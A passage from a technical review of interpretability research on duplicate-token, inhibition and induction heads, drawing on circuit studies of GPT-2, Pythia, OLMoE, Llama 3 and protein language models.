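| Negative mover head 19.1 | lowers the subject's score | almost inactive |

The heads that detect the repeat do much the same thing in both tasks. The heads that read their output determine whether the model uses or avoids the repeated item.

### Counting the shared heads

To measure the overlap, Merullo and colleagues kept the 2% most important heads at each stage of path patching for each task. This gave 32 heads, of which 25 (78%) were in both circuits. The three inhibition heads and head 19.1 were only in the Mary-and-John circuit, and the three content gatherers were only in the Colored Objects circuit. The circuits therefore have 29 and 28 heads. Two random sets of those sizes from the model's 384 heads would share about two.

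The size of the gap matters more than the exact percentage. The researchers chose a 2% cut-off because it was the strictest that still included the heads with a role in each task, and they say they have no exact way to quantify overlap. The figure is also based only on the heads, not on whether the connections between them are the same.

Two other tasks give a better baseline for this overlap than chance. In one, the model predicts a plausible end year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Of the 18 components in its circuit, four also appear in the Colored Objects circuit and three in the Mary-and-John circuit. In the other, the model names the capital of a country, and four of the 16 components in its circuit appear in both. These figures are shares of the new circuit alone, whereas the 78% is a share of the two circuits combined. Counted the same way,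 25 of the 28 heads in the Colored Objects circuit (89%) are also in the Mary-and-John circuit.

Neither baseline task adds evidence about duplicate-token heads. The capitals task shares only mover heads. The year task repeats the token "17", but the shared heads are one mover head and three induction heads, which attend to the "32" after the first "17".

The overlap also seems to shrink in larger models. In GPT-2 large, the two tasks shared five of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output. In GPT-2 XL they shared none, although most of the heads still behaved as mover heads. This comparison covers only the last stage of the circuit, so the tasks could still share the heads that detect repeats.

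### Raising accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%

The inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects, but they don't help. They spread their attention over the answer to the solved example and all three colours in the list. Patching them slightly improved performance, raising the logit difference by 1% to 3%. Since the three colours have no earlier copies in the list, these heads can evidently attend to candidate answers without a repeat signal.

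Merullo and colleagues then forced the heads to do what the Mary-and-John circuit would predict. At the final colon, they split each head's attention equally between the two wrong colours:

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 49.6% |
| negative mover head 19.1 | 78.1% |
| inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 | 81.5% |
| all four | 93.7% |

The change introduced no new errors. The gain from head 19.1 is unsurprising because this head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The gain from the inhibition heads is more informative. On prompts the model already got right, the intervention reduced the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours by 8.7% on average and roughly tripled those heads' contribution to the right answer. Head 12.3 also lowers the colours' scores directly, but not by enough to explain the improvement.

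This intervention shows that the inhibition and mover heads work together on colours much as they do on names. It gives no evidence about the duplicate-token heads, because forcing the attention patterns removes any influence the repeat signal would have on those patterns. It also can't make the model more accurate in practice, because choosing the two wrong colours requires knowing the right answer.

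Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model can't activate the inhibition heads correctly on its own because information about which object the question concerns arrives too late. The content gatherers are mostly in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the last token may not yet hold a clear signal. This is speculation, but it would explain why GPT-2 medium can rule out wrong names but not wrong colours.

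### Laundry List: the item missing from the second list

In *Talking Heads*, the same three researchers returned to GPT-2 small and designed a task, Laundry List, to activate its inhibition heads. In the prompt, a shopper plans to buy a plate, a pear, a pen and a textbook, then gets the plate, the pen and the pear. The prompt ends with "and then the", and the correct next word is "textbook", the only item that has not been repeated. With two items, this is close to the Mary-and-John task, but the list can be any length.

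The study used 250 prompts for each length from 3 to 20, with objects drawn from a set of 22. It shuffled the second list and varied the wording so that a model couldn't solve the task just by continuing a repeated sequence with induction heads.

GPT-2 small got 64% right with three objects, and its accuracy fell as the list grew. It also tended to choose the last item of the first list, whether or not that was the answer. Its three-object result is close to the 60.8% that Rai and colleagues found for sentences in which John and Mary give a drink to Sam, which have the same structure. GPT-2 small therefore seems to have trouble suppressing two items at once, whether they are people or objects. Larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, also got worse with longer lists, but more slowly. The largest Pythia model tested did well up to about ten objects.

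At the last token, the inhibition heads attend to all the repeated objects and suppress them. One direction is enough to carry the signal when there are only two names, but with more objects, changing a single component could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last item. The study therefore varied three components together, each from −100 to 100 in steps of ten, which gives 9,261 combinations. (It lists them as 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10. The last is probably a slip for 8.10.1, because the study uses 8.6.10 as a control elsewhere.)

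Different regions of this three-dimensional space made the mover head attend to different positions in the list. The first and last objects had their own regions, and each added object took up a wedge between them. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and broke up. The researchers think this crowding is why the model fails on long lists.

They then set the three components to values in the region for the correct object. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight, it rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. As with the colours, the intervention requires knowing the correct answer, in this case its position in the list. The model still failed on 14% of the three-object lists, so the inhibition signal can't be the only thing that limits accuracy.

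The study did not test any duplicate-token heads on Laundry List, so it is still unknown whether they supply this signal. They are a plausible source because heads 0.1, 0.5 and 3.0 respond to repeated tokens of any kind. The shopper plans to buy "a plate" and later gets "the plate", so only the noun matches. Knocking out the duplicate-token heads at every repeated object would show how much the inhibition heads depend on them in this task.

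### Inhibition heads in ordinary text

*Talking Heads* also reports that, in web text, the inhibition heads are mainly active in lists and other places where a repetition would be wrong. At a comma or an "and", for example, they attend to items already in the list, as in "serotonin, dopamine, and".

This evidence consists of selected examples. The examples for head 8.6 fit the description well, with phrases such as "murder, or steal" and "eating and drinking", but many of the examples for heads 7.3 and 7.9 come from running text with no obvious list.

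If the description is right, the inhibition heads do more than respond to duplicates. "Serotonin" has occurred only once when the list reaches its final "and", so no duplicate-token head would mark it, but the model should still avoid repeating it. Along with the unrepeated colours in GPT-2 medium, this suggests that a repeat signal is only one of several inputs that can direct an inhibition head.

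### Heads that fit the definition under another name

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the model must continue a pattern of arbitrary tokens. After "cat pin cat" and "sun rod sun", for instance, "map jug" should continue with "map" (the ABA rule). After "cat pin pin" and "sun rod rod", it should continue with "jug" (the ABB rule). Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, gets 95% right after two examples.

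The study finds early "symbol abstraction heads" that attend from the last token of each example to its earlier copy, which is the attention pattern that defines a duplicate-token head. The study's hypothesis is that these heads pass on the position of the earlier copy within the example rather than the token's identity, which is close to what Wang and colleagues proposed for duplicate-token heads.

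To test this, Yang and colleagues patched between prompts whose examples ended in the same token but followed different rules. The patch shifted the model towards the other rule's answer, and the effect was concentrated in early layers at the last token of each example. The heads' outputs were also similar for different tokens with the same role. This is good evidence that the repeat signal does not depend on the particular token.

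The evidence that individual heads detect copies is weaker. In an ABB example, the earlier copy is also the previous token, so a previous-token head would attend to the right place without comparing tokens. The published attention patterns are weighted averages over ten heads, which could include some that match tokens and others that attend to the previous token. Measuring each head's duplicate score on random tokens would distinguish the two kinds of head.

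Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found three heads of this kind in a much smaller transformer that they trained from scratch on a similar task. The later steps differ from those in Llama 3, where one group of heads predicts the role of the next token and another finds the token with that role. The small model instead stores the two candidate tokens in separate subspaces at the last position and rotates them according to the rule so that the right one lines up with the output. As with names and colours, heads with the same attention pattern can feed different mechanisms.

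*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), which studies how models keep track of objects in labelled boxes, also found heads that fit the definition of duplicate-token heads. It used path patching to identify four groups of heads. When the prompt asks about a box, Group C heads attend from the box's label to the previous mention of that label and pass on positional information. Group B heads carry this information to the last token, and Group A heads attend to the object and raise its score.

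The repeat therefore leads to the answer, as it does in Colored Objects. Group C collects the object's position, which Group D heads have already written at the earlier label, rather than just passing on the label's own position. A first-layer duplicate-token head could not do this, because no earlier heads could have written the object's position for it to collect.

The role of duplicate-token heads is less certain in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*. A docstring is the description inside a function, and it usually lists the arguments in the same order as the function's first line. The circuit predicts the next argument name, so it must copy a name that has already occurred. The researchers speculated that head 1.2, a duplicate-token head, reduces the mover heads' attention to repeated names, but their patching experiments did not test this. The circuit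 also recovers at most half of the model's performance.

### Circuits that show only induction heads

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) examines syllogisms such as "All A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are". The answer is C, but the early layers favour B because the conclusion starts with the same words as the first premise. Induction heads collect information about the middle term B, which occurs in both premises, and the model then suppresses B. A mover stage carries the remaining information to the last position.

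This closely resembles the Mary-and-John circuit, and the model again has to avoid the repeated item. But the heads the study identifies at the duplication step are induction heads, so the study is evidence for a repeat signal and not for duplicate-token heads.

Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, study sentences in which a repetition looks redundant but isn't. If Mary will study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France, it is natural to continue "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or" with "France". People did so in 72.3% of cases, compared with 28.2% after a control sentence that only listed the countries. Most of the larger language models also repeated the country after the first sentence but not after the control.

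To explain this, Boguraev and colleagues looked at nine heads in Llama 2 7B that earlier work had identified as important for induction. These heads attend strongly from the last token to the second "France" in the matching sentences but not in the control. The study reports the heads' average attention but doesn't intervene on them or examine duplicate-token heads.

Duplicate-token heads would also be of little use in this task. The last token is "or", which has occurred several times, so a duplicate-token head there would attend to every earlier "or" and could not single out a country. An induction head that matches "Germany or" would attend to the "France" that followed the earlier "Germany or". This explanation also fits the finding that the heads respond much less when the first sentence has "France or Germany" instead, because "Germany or" then has no earlier match. The mechanism in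 this task outputs the repeated country, unlike in the Mary-and-John task, where it uses the repeated name as input.

The control is weak evidence that the model suppresses copying. Its first sentence lists countries without the word "or", so the induction heads may stay inactive only because there is no match. Keeping "Germany or France" in the control while removing the two fields of study would not resolve this, since Boguraev and colleagues expect such a sentence to make the repetition acceptable. Patching the nine heads would at least show whether the prediction depends on them.

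## Other models, and how the heads arise in training

Outside GPT-2 small, much of the evidence for duplicate-token heads comes only from attention patterns, without interventions that test whether the model uses the heads' output. For example, Balogh's counts for GPT-2 large and Pythia-160M come from attention in short sentences. In GPT-2 medium, however, path patching traced an effect on the answer.

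Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, removed single duplicate-token heads from OLMoE 1B-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, of which about one billion are active for any given token. With that experiment, the evidence for each model looks like this:

| Model | Evidence from attention | Evidence from intervention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | random tokens, names, ordinary text | path patching and knockouts on the Mary-and-John task |
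| GPT-2 medium | random tokens | path patching on the Mary-and-John task and Colored Objects |
| GPT-2 large, Pythia-160M | repeated words in Balogh's short sentences | none in the same study |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | random tokens | removal of single heads, on an induction test |
| Llama 3 70B | averages over ten heads | patching at the last token of each example |

These experiments used no Gemma or Qwen models and tested only English text and random tokens, not other languages. Rai and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B do almost perfectly on sentences in which both names repeat, but accuracy doesn't identify the heads responsible. Balogh's largest model has 708 million parameters, and Balogh leaves open whether the findings hold for frontier models. The evidence from larger models is thin, consisting mainly of the pattern task in Llama 3 and single heads such as the one in Claude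 Haiku 3.5 that links newlines. Both models date from 2024.

### Induction heads that become duplicate-token heads

Xu's test sequences have 256 random tokens. Each contains a pair A B and ends with a second A, so the correct next token is B. A head's selectivity is its attention from the second A to a target position, divided by a baseline for the other positions. This ratio measures duplicate detection when the target is the first A and induction when the target is B.

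Xu applied the test to OLMoE at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The earliest dates from 20 billion tokens, 0.4% of the way through. Four heads had different histories:

| Head | Induction selectivity, early to final | Final pattern and its selectivity | Accuracy lost when removed from the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.15 | never above 1 | duplicate-token, 181 | 3.2 points |
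| 6.1 | 156 to 1 | duplicate-token, 226 | 3.1 points |
| 7.15 | 165 to 3 | duplicate-token, 150 | not given separately |
| 10.2 | 59 to 20 | first token of the text, 585 | 0.3 points |

Removing random heads from the same layer as 3.15 lowered accuracy by 0.48 points on average. The final models got only about 4% to 5% of these sequences right, so removing 3.15 or 6.1 eliminated most of their correct answers. The low starting accuracy also makes the measurement fragile, and Xu estimated chance variation from only four to eight control runs. The comparison between 6.1 and 10.2 is still informative because both heads largely lost the induction pattern, but only 6.1, which began attending to earlier copies, still mattered.

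Xu concludes that finding the earlier copy is one step of induction, and that a head can move from one step to the other while staying in the circuit. This fits induction through queries, although path patching found no significant such effect in GPT-2 small. Removing a head doesn't show where its output goes, so testing whether the two models differ here would require patching from head 3.15 into the queries of OLMoE's later induction heads.

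When a head changes from one type to the other, its attention moves by one position. This would happen if, during training, the head stopped matching on the trace of the previous token in each key and started matching on that position's own token. This explanation is a guess, because Xu tracked the heads' attention but not their QK matrices.

OLMoE is the only one of Xu's three models in which induction heads turned into duplicate-token heads. In Pythia 1B, the heads that lost the induction pattern began attending to the first token instead, and removing them from the final model did no harm. Xu had only one training run per model, which is too few to tell how common either outcome is.

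### Below chance before recovery

Xu's earliest OLMoE checkpoint comes too late to show how 3.15 formed. Pythia's checkpoints are better suited to this because they start with the untrained model. According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, induction heads appear in most Pythia models soon after two billion tokens of training. Name mover heads appear between two and eight billion tokens, during or just before the models learn the Mary-and-John task. Duplicate-token heads are not among the four types whose emergence the study compares across model sizes.

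*Detection Without Suppression*, a 2026 study, observed 15 training runs across two model families, three sizes and nine variants of seed, data or initial weights. In these runs, accuracy on the task fell below 50% during this period before it recovered, so for a while the models usually ranked "John", the repeated name, above the correct one.

The study also trained linear probes on Pythia-160M's internal vectors. These simple classifiers predicted whether the name at S2 had occurred before. During the dip, they were 99% accurate, while the model's accuracy on the task was 41%. The study interprets this to mean that the model already detects the repeat but doesn't yet suppress the repeated name.

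However, a probe reached about 89% on a network with random weights. The heads in such a network still attend to earlier positions, so the vector at S2 contains traces of the earlier names as well as the current one, and the MLPs combine these traces in thousands of arbitrary ways. Because the probe is trained on labelled examples, it can pick out a combination that happens to correlate with repetition. The probe can also use accidental patterns in the prompts, for instance if some names appear at S2 more often in one class than in the other.

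Training can therefore account for at most the rise from 89% to 99%, which cuts the error rate from 11% to 1%. But the probe can't show which component caused this improvement or whether any later head uses the information.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the same dip and tested the role of this kind of information by removing a direction from which a probe could read duplication. This made the model's answers worse, whereas it should have improved them if the information caused the preference for "John".

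### The sign flip at S2

*Detection Without Suppression* reports that the effect of the vector at S2 reverses during training. Replacing that vector with the one from a sentence without a repeat raised the logit difference by 0.94 during the dip and lowered it by 4.13 after recovery. The same replacement at another position had an effect of 0.000. If the two sentences differ only at S2 and the control position comes earlier, the vectors there would be identical, so the control could only have given zero.

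Dahiya and Blondin got nearly the same flip in Pythia-160M, and then got it again with random noise:

| Pythia-160M | Lowest point of the dip | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference of the unmodified model | −0.753 | 3.790 |
| Change when S2 gets its state from a sentence without the repeat | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Change when S2 gets a random vector of the same length | +0.920 | −4.126 |

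The noise contains no name and no information about whether one is repeated. The flip therefore shows that the state at S2 hurts early and helps late, but it doesn't show that a repetition signal causes either effect.

Dahiya and Blondin attribute the early harm to copying. They picked out 21 of the model's 144 heads whose output at END hurt the right answer. Replacing that output with its average over sentences without a repeat raised the logit difference by 0.80. They then replaced only the values these heads read at S1 with those of another name. The score for "John" fell by 2.0 and the score for the other name rose by 2.3, so the heads copy the name they read. A name that occurs twice gives such heads two places to copy from, which is enough to favour it without any duplicate detection.

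Replacing the second "John" with a third name raised accuracy at the lowest point from 30.9% to 50.4%, about chance, which fits this account. Most of the change came from a lower score for "John". The preference for "John" is also weak in absolute terms. At the lowest point, "John" had an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and in almost 99% of prompts the model's top prediction was neither name.

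The main change during recovery is in suppression. Judging by the effect of replacing each head, head 8.9 lowers the repeated name's score more than any other component in the final Pythia-160M. At the lowest point, this head gave S2 less than 1% of its attention from END. That share rose to 85% a thousand training steps later and was 93% at the end of training.

Dahiya and Blondin then copied this head's final weights into the model at its lowest point and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%, and the logit difference rose from −0.753 to 0.849. The same change raised accuracy to 89.3% in Pythia 410M and 81.0% in Pythia 1B.

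The transplant seems to be better evidence for early detection than the probe because the mature head could use what the early model had written, but that head might not need a repetition signal. It could be a copy suppression head, like head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, and respond to "John" during the dip because earlier layers favour that name. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that such heads in Pythia help the task by lowering the score of the wrong name, which copying would otherwise favour because it is repeated. If head 8.9 works this way, the transplant would succeed without any duplicate-token head. Knocking out only the duplicate-token heads at S2 in the early model would be a better test than using the S2 state from a sentence without a repeat, which would also remove the name.

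The flip also occurs outside these three Pythia models. Replacing the state at S2 had opposite effects early and late in Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, and in OLMo-1B, where the early gain was only 0.045. Two separately trained GPT-2 models showed a similar flip when Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the first MLP. These experiments show how widespread the flip is, but not that the same heads cause it, and none of them isolates duplicate-token heads.

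So the order of events for those heads is still unknown. Pythia-160M has four heads that met Balogh's criteria at the end of training. Measuring their duplicate scores around step 2000, when the released model's accuracy is lowest, would show whether they already find earlier copies of a token.

### Small models that train only on this task

Pythia and GPT-2 learn the task as a by-product of predicting text. A model trained only on this task can solve it with a much smaller circuit. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* trains such models on short symbolic inputs. Each input consists of a start token, two different names, one of these names again, and a marker at which the model must output the name that appeared only once. With six names there are 60 possible inputs, and every training batch contains all of them.

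A one-layer model with a single head gives each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. With two heads, the model solves the task perfectly. One head attends from the marker to the first two names and copies both. The other attends mainly to the position of the third name, and its output points roughly towards the right name and away from the wrong one. Write $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ for the vectors of the three names in order. An idealised version of the circuit computes

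$$(n_1 + n_2) - n_3$$

The third name, $n_3$, always repeats $n_1$ or $n_2$, so the circuit doesn't have to detect a repeat. It can subtract whatever name is third, which leaves only the unrepeated name. Consistent with this, a two-head model without position vectors gets only about 70% right.

A duplicate-token head could not help the one-layer model. The head would have to compare names at the third name, and the model has no second layer to carry the result from there to the marker. The head could not make the comparison at the marker itself, because the query there contains no name.

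The study nevertheless reports that the second head attends to whichever of the first two names is not repeated. That would require information about the third name, which a head in this model can't use in the way the description suggests. The score from the marker to position $j$ depends only on the token $t_j$ and on $j$. Writing it as $u(t_j, j)$, the ratio of the weights on the first two names is

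$$\frac{a_1}{a_2} = e^{\,u(t_1, 1) - u(t_2, 2)}$$

The third name doesn't appear in it. For a given pair of names in a given order, the head splits its attention between them in the same ratio whichever name repeats.

Averages over many name pairs can hide this. Suppose each mention of "Ann" attracts nine times as much attention as each mention of "Bob", wherever it stands, and ignore the start token and the marker (the numbers are invented):

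| Input | First name | Second name | Third name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann Bob Bob | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Bob Ann Ann | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Average when the second name repeats | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Ann Bob Ann | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Bob Ann Bob | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Average when the first name repeats | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

The head only prefers "Ann" to "Bob", but on average it attends more to the unrepeated name than to the first mention of the repeated one. This happens because attention weights must sum to one, so the mentions of the repeated name compete with each other for attention. The published attention maps are averages of this kind, so they are not evidence that the head has identified the repeat.

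A model with two layers of one head each does compare the names. In the first layer, the third name attends more to the other name than to its own earlier copy. (The study labels its two input patterns inconsistently, and this description follows the labels in its figures.) This head is the reverse of a duplicate-token head, because its QK circuit favours a mismatch. The head in the second layer then attends to the third name, where it can pick up what the first layer collected. Subtracting the first layer's output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100%, and subtracting it from the values cut accuracy by about 93%.

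Neither model contains a duplicate-token head, so the symbolic task can be solved without one. Natural sentences are harder because the repeated name doesn't always appear in the same position. The study didn't test longer or more varied inputs.

### Fine-tuning the circuit

GPT-2 small already has duplicate-token heads, and further training on the task seems to strengthen its circuit without replacing it. Besides the growth in logit difference and in the number of heads, Chhabra and colleagues found that the original heads attend differently after fine-tuning. They copied attention patterns from the fine-tuned model into the original one, head by head, and report that this improved performance for each head in the original circuit, including the three duplicate-token heads. These three may therefore attend more sharply to earlier copies, but the study's detailed analysis concerns the name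 mover heads.

Fine-tuning on wrong answers is a harder test of the circuit. In one data set, Chhabra and colleagues replaced the recipient's name at the end of each sentence with a random name. After three passes through the data, the model still favoured "Mary" in one example, but only slightly, with a logit of 21.70 against 21.40 for "Elizabeth". The name mover heads could no longer copy the recipient's name, and the researchers traced the damage to the S-inhibition heads. They found no new mechanism that worked against the task.

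Training on another data set made the model end the sentence with the subject's own name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". A model could learn this while keeping its duplicate-token heads intact, since the repeated name is now the answer and only the later heads have to treat it differently. Chhabra and colleagues again attribute the change to heads that were already in the circuit. When they retrained corrupted models on correct sentences, the original mechanisms returned after very few passes. This quick recovery would be easier to explain if the early heads had kept detecting repeats, but knocking out the duplicate-token heads in the corrupted model would test this more directly.

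### Repeated segments in proteins

Repeat detection also matters in models that don't process language. Many proteins contain a repeated segment of amino acids, sometimes with mutations. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) examined how two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, use these segments to fill in a hidden amino acid. ESM-3 was right 99.8% of the time on random sequences with an exact repeat, 99.0% on natural proteins with exact repeats, and 79.0% when the two copies differed.

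The circuit for inexact repeats in ESM-3 contains most of the components of the other two and also works on exact repeats. Among its 149 most consistently selected heads, Pomerants and colleagues found 99 that attend a fixed number of positions away, 43 that prefer certain amino acids, and a small group of induction heads. The fixed-offset heads, together with neurons that respond to chemically similar amino acids, first collect information about the surrounding sequence. The induction heads then attend to the matching position in the other copy of the segment and copy the amino acid there.

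None of the three groups is a duplicate-token type, and such heads would be of little use for this task. There are only 20 standard amino acids, so each occurs about ten times in a random sequence of 200, and an earlier copy of a single amino acid is almost no evidence that a segment repeats. The hidden position also has no token to match, so a head has to rely on the neighbours.

Induction heads and duplicate-token heads can nevertheless have the same attention patterns in these models. ESM-3 predicts the token at the current position, whereas GPT-2 predicts the next one, so ESM-3's induction heads attend to the corresponding position in another copy of a repeat, not the position after it. If the repeat is exact and the current amino acid is visible, the corresponding position holds the same token, so a duplicate-token head would attend there too. Sequences in which single amino acids recur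 with different neighbours would distinguish the two types, because a duplicate-token head would still attend to the other occurrences, while an induction head should not.
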